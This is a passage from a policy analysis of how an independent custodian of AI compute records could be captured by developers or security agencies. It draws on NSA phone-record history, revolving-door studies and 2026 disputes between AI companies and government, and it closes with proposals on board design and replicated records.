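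In March 2014 Obama proposed leaving the records with the phone companies. By January 2015 the press was reporting that his administration had abandoned the idea of having a private third party hold them. A federal appeals court ruled in May that the bulk programme went beyond what the law allowed, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection of phone records. The NSA now needed a court order based on a specific number or similar identifier, and could obtain records only up to two hops away (the number's contacts and their contacts). The old programme ended that November.

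### What happened when phone companies kept the records

The new system made it much harder for the NSA to search for someone without a judge's approval, but the agency still received a great deal of data. In 2017 it had 40 targets and received about 534 million call records, many of them duplicates, or more than 13 million per target. Outsiders could see how much data so few targets produced because the government had to publish these totals every year.

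In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the records it had received under the new system since 2015. Phone companies had sent some records that the NSA had no authority to receive, and it could not separate them from the rest. The NSA found another problem later that year and suspended the programme in early 2019. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020. By then the programme had cost about $100 million, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the programme had only twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

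The phone companies sent the NSA the extra records because of technical errors, and there is no sign that they meant it as a favour. Separate ownership did not prevent the over-disclosure. The companies had to produce large amounts of data quickly and had little reason to check whether the order covered each record. A compute custodian would need to test its exports and keep a copy of what it sent, so that a reviewer could find such errors before three years of records became unusable.

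Congress's decision to leave phone records with the phone companies would work less well for compute records. A phone company gains nothing by hiding an ordinary customer's calls, but a cloud company with a stake in an AI developer has a motive to hide that developer's records, even if it resists demands from security agencies.

Compute records also lose more of their value than phone records do when they are split among companies. An analyst who starts with one phone number can ask each phone company for that number's calls, but checking whether a training run exceeds a compute threshold requires combining the providers' figures, even if the detailed records stay with each provider.

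For the same reason, the objection to a private third party is somewhat weaker for compute. The custodian would also serve AI regulators, accident investigators, and developers trying to prove that they had stayed under a threshold. These users would notice if the records became unreliable, and some could complain in public. They would offer less protection if security agencies provided most of the custodian's funding or made most of the requests it received, so the custodian should publish the agencies' share of each.

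## What job moves do to oversight

A custodian's engineer who hopes for a job at an AI developer has a reason to do that developer favours, but might also become stricter to show future employers how much they can find. Researchers have looked for both effects among patent examiners, credit analysts, securities lawyers and bank regulators. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they measured different things. In all four groups, those who left mostly went to private employers, so the research is more informative about moves to developers than about moves to security agencies.

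### Why a past or future job might matter

The usual worry is that officials favour the companies they would like to work for. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, quotes Barney Frank, the congressman who complained about the late SWIFT briefings, as saying that it goes against human nature to criticise a company and then hope it will hire you. Economists call this rent-seeking, or a quid pro quo. It does not require a deal, because both sides can learn from past behaviour and industry custom what they stand to gain (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023, *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*). Whistleblower rules and checks on meetings can deter bribery, which needs an explicit agreement, but they have little to detect when there is no such agreement.

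Economic models published in the 1990s make the opposite prediction. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls it the human capital hypothesis. If companies hire officials for their expertise, officials have a reason to become experts, and they can show their ability through tough results. Much therefore depends on why a company hires, because one that wants someone who understands the rules will reward different behaviour from one that wants someone with friends inside the agency.

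Officials might also favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for help in following them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) call this regulatory schooling in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. The harm would come from needless complexity rather than leniency. An engineer at a custodian who had drafted a 200-page standard for counting operations would be very employable once developers had to comply with it.

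Finally, an official who previously spent ten years at a developer may find its explanations natural, much like the cultural capture that Kwak described in banking. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on staff who leave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inconclusive and instead examined the risk from elites who join it.

### Patent examiners and credit analysts

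The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there decide whether to grant patents, and law firms usually file the applications for inventors. Many examiners later join those firms. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about 1.02 million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

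Patent examiners who left for a law firm had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to that firm than to others. The gap in grant rates was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, against an average rate of 63%. The lower figures compare each examiner's decisions on a future employer with their decisions on other firms, so an examiner's general leniency alone does not explain them. Examiners also could not easily pick out good applications from a favoured firm, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit.

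An examiner might still have admired a firm's work, approved more of it and later applied for a job there for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several checks on this:

- The gap averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private job growth but 7.4 in weak years, as one would expect if examiners were thinking about jobs.
- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points in the strictest comparison. These were presumably firms where they might have worked.
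- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were also more likely to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their findings don't imply explicit agreements. An examiner may just avoid annoying someone who might soon decide whether to hire them.

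Credit analysts show a similar but smaller effect. They work for private agencies that rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, and some leave to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies, which should also have noticed if a company had really become safer. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but the study found no sign of inflation for the other companies they rated. The inflated ratings also became less informative about credit quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings, which they call modest.

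Staff who favour one company can still be good at their jobs. ProMarket reports Kempf's finding that analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except for those granted to future employers and firms nearby. An agency that banned such moves might therefore lose some of its best staff.

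### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms, 11% went elsewhere, and the rest were still at the SEC when data collection ended. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They did not count victories, because 93% of the cases ended in settlements.

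As a group, SEC lawyers who joined private firms differed from their colleagues only in winning higher damages in cases that involved damages. The results were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. They had been tougher on all three measures. A rise in the future employer's specialisation in such defence work from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% rise in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% rise in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

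Lawyers bound for specialist firms were, however, more lenient on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those settings, connections may have been worth more than a reputation for toughness. A smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings allowed a limited test of shared outlook. In that sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms did not get systematically different results from their colleagues.

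The study covers only cases in which the SEC had already decided to sue. The SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated but did not charge, so the study would not include a case that a lawyer had quietly dropped. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told the New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues checked for this problem indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would have found hardest to drop, and again found no sign of leniency. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) examined how they had measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight, since the result depends on both.

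Lucca and colleagues collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More people left for private employers around times of strict enforcement, and more joined the regulators too. If regulators traded leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at those times. Lucca and colleagues think regulatory schooling fits better, since strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable.

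However, they acknowledge that they had totals for each state, regulator and year, not individual decisions. A regulator could have enforced the law strictly overall while one of its examiners favoured a particular bank. They also acknowledge that they did not measure how complex the rules were, so their results are consistent with regulatory schooling but do not show that anyone made a rule more complicated to profit from it.

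Their CVs also show that bank regulators have trouble keeping staff. About 88% of people who started at one in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and more people left for private employers when the economy was good.

### Why the results differ

The patent and credit studies compared how one official treated different companies. The SEC study mainly compared how tough different lawyers were on average, and the bank study counted people changing jobs. An official can easily be tough on average and lenient towards one company. Suppose an analyst at a custodian rejects 50 of 90 explanations from other developers but only two of ten from a future employer. The analyst's overall rejection rate is 52%, which looks unusually strict if colleagues reject 45%.

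Prospective employers can also see more of the work in some of these jobs than in others. A law firm can read about an SEC lawyer's victories in court records, but patent examiners don't become well known for refusing weak patents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes from a wider set of studies that the effects of job moves vary by agency. Averaging these results into a single effect and applying it to compute records would be a mistake.

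| Job | What resembles work at a custodian | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | One person makes many low-profile judgements under light supervision | Examiners deal with hundreds of law firms, and a custodian with a few developers |
| Credit analyst | The analyst judges the same companies year after year, partly on information they supply | Agencies publish their ratings, and rivals rate the same companies |
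| SEC trial lawyer | Tough work could impress a future employer | Courts and journalists can see the results |
| Bank regulator | Staff apply technical rules to companies they know well | The available study counts job moves, not decisions |

The patent examiner is probably the closest match for an analyst who decides whether a computing job was a training run. Patent supervisors must review every decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a formality, because supervisors are busy and rejecting a decision slows down their unit. Review at a custodian with a backlog could easily become a formality too. If the custodian assigned one analyst to each developer, the work would be more like a credit analyst's. The SEC lawyers are the least similar, because the custodian's most important choice may be not to ask a question, and deHaan and colleagues could not observe that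 stage.

Favouritism would also be hard to detect from a custodian's own statistics. Suppose analysts normally accept 65% of explanations without further checks, but one who will later join a developer accepts 75% of that developer's. An auditor would need about 330 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the developer sent 40 explanations a year, all to this analyst, collecting 330 would take more than eight years. Tabakovic and Wollmann could find the effect because they had a million decisions. An auditor at a custodian would do better to recheck individual files.

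### Leaving for a developer or compute provider

After two years, patent examiners typically earned about $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, while a patent attorney could start at as much as $160,000. The gap in AI is probably much wider. In 2025, the maximum on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200. That December, OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness to manage severe risks from its models. That post was senior, and some federal bodies can pay above the usual limit, so the difference overstates what an ordinary engineer would gain by moving. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below OpenAI's offer.

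A large pay gap gives officials a stronger reason to want the next job, but what they do to get it depends on what developers are looking for. The prospect of a job could make the custodian's engineers more careful if developers mainly wanted people who could design reliable compute accounting, but it would encourage leniency if developers wanted fewer questions about their training runs. In the patent data, favouritism was strongest when private employers were hiring, so a custodian that opened during an AI boom would face a higher risk of it.

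Expertise can also be a problem. A securities lawyer who joins a defence firm uses knowledge of the SEC to argue cases the SEC already knows about. A former custodian engineer might know that the classifier ignores jobs on fewer than 5,000 chips, and the new employer could use this to hide a run, even if the engineer had been scrupulous while at the custodian. The engineer would also remember roughly how much compute rival developers had used. None of the four main studies measured what people took with them when they left.

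Moves to compute providers matter for similar reasons. A list of staff who had left for AI developers would not include an engineer who joined Microsoft's cloud business, even though Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI. A lenient analyst could also help a provider hide its own careless measurement, as well as a customer's training run.

### Leaving for a security agency or its contractors

None of the four main studies tests whether officials favour an intelligence agency they later join, or a contractor that works for one. It is therefore only a prediction, though an obvious one, that an analyst who wanted such a job would hand over more records than the rules allow. We cannot use the patent results to estimate the size of this effect, because the public can read a patent granted as a favour to a law firm, while an analyst may favour a security agency under an order that nobody can discuss.

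The human capital hypothesis is also less reassuring for custodians. SEC lawyers show their skill by being tough on the companies that their future employers defend, so their ambition can serve the public. An analyst at a custodian might impress an intelligence agency by tracing a foreign military's purchases through a chain of front companies. That would be good work if a lawful order covered the records, but without one the analyst would be impressing the agency by breaking the rules. An agency might value an analyst who insisted on proper orders, but it could also find them tiresome.

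Money is probably a weaker attraction at intelligence agencies, which pay government salaries, although contractors can offer more, especially to people who already have security clearances. Pay data would not reveal other ways an agency might gain influence. An analyst might move because the work seemed important or because an old colleague asked. People who came to the custodian from intelligence work might also trust an agency's requests, even if they didn't want to return.

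Even if a custodian's staff could leave for either developers or government, they might not go to both in practice. Platt (2021) examined whether SEC lawyers join the firms that sue companies on behalf of investors. The lawyers have relevant skills, and Platt estimated that revenue per lawyer at one leading investor-side firm compared well with that at the leading defence firms. Yet Platt wrote in ProMarket that the door between the SEC and investor-side firms "does not revolve". Similarly, almost all the engineers who leave a custodian might go to developers, or almost all the lawyers to government.

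Researchers would have trouble studying moves from custodians to security agencies with the methods that worked elsewhere. Lucca and colleagues relied on CVs that people had posted online, but intelligence staff may leave out an employer or describe it vaguely. Tabakovic and Wollmann matched examiners to a public register of patent practitioners, and no such register exists for people with security clearances. A custodian could collect some of this information by asking departing staff where they are going, when secrecy rules let them answer.

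### Moves in public view

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA, is the best-known link between an AI developer and a security agency. OpenAI appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee in June 2024, citing his cybersecurity experience (OpenAI, 2024). According to Inside Philanthropy, he still held both positions in August 2026, and the committee can require fixes or delays before OpenAI releases a model.

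Nakasone therefore knows how a large intelligence agency works and helps oversee a company whose compute use the agency might want to examine. He could help OpenAI protect its models from foreign spies, which is an ordinary reason for the company to want him. He could also make it easier for the company and the agency to reach informal understandings. His career shows that he has the contacts, but not that he has used them to influence any record or pass on any data, so it is not enough to show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

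Another senior defence official, Dan Driscoll, left his post as Secretary of the Army in September 2026, and on November 2 OpenAI announced that he would become its senior counselor for national security modernization. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who sees a trend of hiring prominent officials to strengthen the company's relationship with government and win business there. OpenAI stresses Driscoll's knowledge of what security institutions need. Employers could easily reward both connections, as Lee's account implies, and expertise, as OpenAI's does, but neither account shows that Driscoll favoured OpenAI while in office.

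Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. He later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, while remaining a senior adviser at CAISI. At CAISI he is to stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. Extending the restriction to other companies' models makes sense because a harsh report on a rival could help OpenAI, but the government also loses an expert's help with evaluations.

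Christiano's public statements are hard to square with the idea that a former employee will simply repeat the company's line. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later he said that AI companies should immediately stop some of their work on algorithms, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These statements do not prove that he is impartial, since a person can criticise an industry in public and still be lenient in a particular case.

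CAISI has also had trouble keeping its directors. Collin Burns left within a week (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who already ran CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Fall gave no reason for leaving, so his departure is not evidence that a developer hired him away. But a custodian with the same turnover would have few senior people who remembered why it had accepted a developer's explanation two years earlier.

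Sometimes one person holds two such jobs at once. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026. An official in that position could help set the rules for a compute-record custodian while overseeing agencies that wanted the custodian's records. A register of job moves would not show this overlap, because Clayton could take the second post without leaving the first.

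These cases all involve prominent people, and three concern one company. They show that people move between developers, public AI bodies and security agencies, but not how many do. At a custodian, most of the important decisions would probably be made by analysts and engineers, whose job moves newspapers would not report.

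## Whether the two pressures cancel or combine

An AI developer usually wants less on record, while a security agency usually wants to see more. Two economic theories give some support to the idea that these pressures will keep a custodian close to its own rules, because each side will resist what the other gains. Both theories rest on conditions that a custodian would often fail to meet. Developers and security agencies also change sides, as they did several times in 2026.

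### When pressure groups compete

*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models a contest between a group that receives a subsidy and a group that pays for it in taxes. Both put money and effort into pressuring the government. The government cannot raise the subsidy without raising the tax, so one group gains influence only when the other loses it. The outcome depends on each group's size, how efficiently it produces pressure, how much extra pressure adds to its influence, and the deadweight cost, which is the value lost when people change their behaviour because of a tax or subsidy.

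Suppose taxpayers lose $120 for every $100 the government collects, and recipients gain only $80 from it. Taxpayers would spend up to $120 to stop the transfer, but recipients would spend at most $80 to get it. If the waste grows, taxpayers push harder and recipients push less. The model can therefore explain why governments sometimes correct market failures and sometimes favour the powerful.

A hidden training run might harm the public far more than it benefited the developer, but Olson expected scattered groups like the public to organise badly. According to Texas Politics' *Special Interest Theory and Group Competition*, the average citizen is not a major factor in this type of theory, in which powerful groups fight among themselves. A custodian under equal pressure from developers and agencies would settle between what the two want, which could be far from what its rules require.

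### Splitting the work between regulators

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort asked whether a government could resist capture by dividing regulation among several officials, none of whom it fully trusts. The idea builds on Laffont's earlier model with Tirole, in which a firm pays its supervisor to stay quiet. If each regulator sees only part of the firm's private information, each can hide less of it in return for a bribe.

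Suppose hiding one fact is worth 4 million dollars to a firm, and hiding two is worth 12 million. A single regulator who has found both facts can demand almost 12 million for silence. Now suppose two regulators have found one fact each, and neither knows whether the firm has a second fact to hide. Each can demand at most 4 million and be sure the firm will accept, for a total of 8 million. The government can then use smaller rewards to get them to report what they found.

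The result holds only if regulators make safe offers, which the firm would accept whatever its hidden characteristics. A regulator who thought there was a 60% chance of a second hidden fact might demand 8 million instead. The firm would sometimes refuse, but the regulator's expected payment would be 4.8 million, more than the safe 4 million. The protection would also weaken if the two regulators shared information and bargained together.

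Separation has drawbacks even when it works. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compares one regulator with two and finds that the firm profits less from its private information under two, but economic efficiency also falls. With compute records, the efficiency loss would probably come from delays and repeated questions.

A custodian might benefit most from splitting its work between an office that measures chip-hours and another that classifies jobs. A developer that wanted to hide a large run might then have to win over both. But the model concerns officials who hide evidence from the government. A security agency that wants a copy of the records needs only one office to give in, and it can choose the weaker one.

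### How both sides can win

The custodian decides what goes into the records and, separately, who may see them. Developers and agencies mostly care about different decisions. The table gives invented values, in millions of dollars, for two breaches of the rules.

| Party | Custodian hides the developer's run | Custodian sends the agency weekly customer files |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | +10 | −2 |
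| Security agency | −1 | +8 |
| Everyone else | −12 | −9 |

The developer and the agency disagree about both decisions. But if the custodian gives way on each one to whichever cares more, it will hide the run and send the files. This can happen even if the developer and the agency never make a deal or know about each other. The developer ends up 8 million ahead and the agency 7 million ahead, while everyone else loses 21 million.

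The agency would resist much harder if it depended on the custodian to find out about the developer's run. If a complete record were worth 9 million to the agency instead of 1 million, the agency and the developer would be fairly evenly matched on that decision. Opposed interests help most in this situation. But an agency that can get the same facts from its own sources, or directly from the developer, has little reason to care whether the official record is complete.

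Each side might also deter the other by threatening to expose improper favours. To do so, a side must know about the favour, be free to talk about it, and have no favour of its own to protect. A developer rarely learns of a secret order, and an agency may prefer to keep what it knows secret. In the earlier example of an official tempted by a developer's job offer, exposure would have cost the official 10 million dollars. An agency that discovered the favour could have controlled the official much more easily, by threatening to reveal it unless the official also handed over records.

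### When developers and governments want the same thing

Developers and security agencies have the clearest common interest when the developer sells to the agency. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic, the company he runs, was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks. He said it had also built custom models for national security customers, who used its systems for work such as intelligence analysis. If a developer trained a model for such a customer, it might want to hide the run from competitors, and the agency might want to hide it from foreign governments, so neither would push for a complete record.

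A government may also protect a company it sees as a national champion. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models, such as those built by the French developer Mistral, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that Mistral nonetheless entered a partnership with a large American compute provider. Such a company's own government might want its compute records kept private while another government's agencies wanted to read them. A custodian that worked across borders could then face demands from one government to suppress records and from the other to over-disclose them, with both citing national security.

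In the United States, the government and the largest developers have moved closer together on oversight. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the plan centres on independent audits and strong internal controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Good audits could catch some false compute records, but a government that prefers self-regulation may be reluctant to give a custodian the power to demand records that developers would rather withhold.

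### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not say that the government had been the first to know. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

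Three days earlier, the NSA had called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies supported the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On the day of the joint statement, the White House circulated it with a statement from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who described cooperation between the companies and the government as essential to commercial leadership and national security.

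There was a good reason for this secrecy, since publishing an attack before banks and hospitals could change their systems would have helped criminals. No known rule required the companies to publish their methods, and nobody has reported that they hid or handed over a compute record, so the episode is not evidence of capture. It does show that two competing developers and several security bodies can agree to keep technical facts secret and coordinate what they tell the public.

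A custodian could have complicated that arrangement. A log that showed an unreleased model suddenly using thousands of chips one week might have helped an outsider guess when a discovery took place, so both the companies and the government would have had reason to keep the entry secret. The custodian could have protected the secret by recording the work in full and delaying access to the entry for, say, six months. If it had left the entry out, accident investigators might never have learned about the work.

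### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had spent much of 2026 in conflict with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Amodei, officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence. He called these threats contradictory because they treated the company as a danger and its model as essential.

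On March 4 Anthropic received a letter confirming the supply chain designation. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that it applied only to customers' use of Anthropic's models as a direct part of contracts with the department. The company went to court, and judges have reached different conclusions:

- In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a designation made under one law. She called it unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports.
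- On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a designation under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the department's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.
- On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so.

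Security agencies did not all treat Anthropic as an opponent during this period. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer Anthropic model after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic signed the White House accord only four days after losing in the appeals court.

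The dispute concerned how the military could use a model, and there is no public sign that the department asked for Anthropic's compute records. But it shows how costly refusal can be. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company argues that the appeals court's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Losing even a fraction of that amount might force a small custodian to close, so its managers would find it much harder to refuse under such a threat.

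A conflict between a developer and an agency could also increase the pressure on a custodian. Officials trying to prove that a company is a security risk might want its compute records as evidence, which would give the company a new reason to keep those records sparse. One advantage of open conflict is that outsiders can learn more about it. Anthropic publicly described the government's threats and two courts examined them, but much less is known about the private talks over cryptography.

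### Comparing the two risks

No independent compute custodian has a track record, so any comparison between suppression and over-disclosure has to rest on the cases from other fields.

| | Suppression for a developer | Over-disclosure to a security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Low for outright deletion, higher for lenient judgements in borderline cases | Fairly high, since it can happen without bad intent |
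| Visibility | Moderate for a deletion, low for a lenient judgement | Low, especially under a secrecy order |
| Reversibility | Good while the provider keeps its bills, poor afterwards | Poor, because analysts cannot unlearn what they have read |
| Who bears the harm | The public, accident victims and developers that reported honestly | Customers, rival or foreign developers, and providers that lose business |

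Over-disclosure seems more likely than suppression overall. SWIFT and the phone companies both sent too much data for technical reasons. Someone would have to take a deliberate risk to suppress records by deleting them. But patent examiners favoured their future employers through many small judgements, and a custodian's analysts could do the same when they assess developers' explanations. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since SWIFT's customers learned about the transfers only because a newspaper exposed them.

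Suppressing records probably has a worse extreme outcome than over-disclosing them. A missing record could delay the investigation of a dangerous model while people were still using it, and restoring the record later would not undo the damage. Over-disclosure usually does less harm in each case, but the harm can build up for years before anyone notices, and it could be severe if a government used the records against a political opponent.

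A custodian should therefore probably guard against over-disclosure in its everyday procedures, because any transfer could reveal too much. It could concentrate its checks for suppression on the largest runs and those near the reporting threshold, which would be few enough for a second analyst to examine each one.

### Which risk different groups fear more

Privacy groups worry most about what governments do with the records they hold. Their objections to the SWIFT programme and Section 702 concerned payments and messages, but the same reasoning readily applies to compute records. Uncollected records cannot leak, so someone who puts privacy first might accept missing a few training runs in exchange for a much smaller database.

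Some supporters of compute governance share part of this concern. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warn that centralising control over compute could encourage companies to attempt regulatory capture and give officials more opportunities to act corruptly or seek power. They would check the identity only of customers who directly buy large amounts of computing power for AI. They also suggest internal inspectors, judicial review, public reports and legal limits on the information regulators can request. These limits would protect most ordinary customers, but not the few large developers whose records agencies would probably want most.

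People who put security first worry more about a private body that can refuse an agency's demands. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect that an AI model with too many restrictions could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Similarly, a custodian that spent a month contesting an order could leave an agency unable to trace a hostile training run. This is a good argument for quick decisions in emergencies but a weaker one for routine access, since an agency can wait for a review when nothing is urgent. The comparison is also limited because the Pentagon can buy AI models from another supplier, while customers cannot move their records if the law creates only one custodian.

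Advocates of private governance prefer several oversight bodies to one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central government regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political reasons. He proposes that the government authorise and oversee multiple private bodies, which would compete to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

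Competition of this kind would limit the damage from any one captured body, and officials could compare the bodies' results. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. But his bodies would certify companies, and keeping compute records is harder to divide among several organisations. Somebody would still have to combine the totals, and that body would face the same pressures as a single custodian. A security agency could also send a legal order to every custodian.

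Ball's preference for regulating companies instead of individual models may be more useful here. He points out that many thresholds written before reasoning models would have failed to cover them. If a developer's duties depended on its overall size and activity, it would gain much less by keeping one run below a threshold, and so would have less reason to pressure the custodian.

### When one protection creates another risk

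The simplest defence against suppression is to keep extra copies of the records, so that nobody can delete an entry without persuading every holder. But an agency that wants to read the records has to persuade only one. If each holder has an independent chance *p* of giving way, then with *n* holders:

chance that every copy loses the entry = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

chance that at least one holder discloses it = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

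Assume each holder has a 10% chance of giving way to pressure to delete the records, and the same chance of giving way to pressure to disclose them. Adding a second holder reduces the risk of complete deletion from 10% to 1%, because both would have to delete their copies, but raises the risk of disclosure from 10% to 19%, because either could disclose. With three holders, the risks are 0.1% and about 27%. The holders' decisions would rarely be fully independent, since one law or threat could affect all of them, but adding holders would still move the two risks in opposite directions.

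Other safeguards have the same problem. Keeping records for ten years helps investigators find an old omission, but it also lets a single order reach ten years of activity. Deleting IP addresses early protects customers but makes it harder to show that five accounts belonged to one developer. A custodian that installs its own meters could come under Section 702. An intelligence agency could assign skilled investigators to look for hidden training runs, but they would need regular access to the records.

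Some protections avoid the trade-off. A provider could send a second holder a digital fingerprint of the record instead of a full copy. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the record and a secret random number. If anyone later altered the record, its code would no longer match the fingerprint. The second holder could then help prove tampering while having almost nothing to disclose. But if the provider had entered the wrong number of chip-hours at the start, the fingerprint would still match.

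## Board composition, voting rules and divided control of the records

If one official decides what a custodian records and who may read it, an outside party has to win over only that official. A board is harder to win over, provided that its members don't all owe their seats to the same person and can't lose them for an unwelcome vote. Its voting rules can also treat suppression and over-disclosure differently, by requiring more votes to release a file than to report a training run. The custodian can also split the key to its files among several people, so that nobody can open them alone.

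### Choosing members and keeping them in office

Suppose a legislature wants five independent board members, meaning people with no current ties to AI developers, compute providers or security agencies. It could let the government, the main opposition party, senior judges, the national audit office and a council of universities each choose one. A developer with influence over one of these bodies would then gain only one seat.

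Staggered terms limit how many board seats any one government can fill. With nine seats and nine-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, so a government in office for four years would fill four, one short of a majority. If terms lasted six years and three seats fell vacant every two years, the same government would fill six.

Members also need some protection from dismissal. Under the usual American rule, the president can remove a member only "for cause", meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and not for voting against the president's wishes.

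In 1991 the scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that public-interest groups should have a formal role in regulation, an arrangement they called tripartism. A group would see everything the regulator saw, join its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to sue them. An official who wanted to do a company a favour would have to do it in front of a group with a reason to object. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that a company might capture the group too, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

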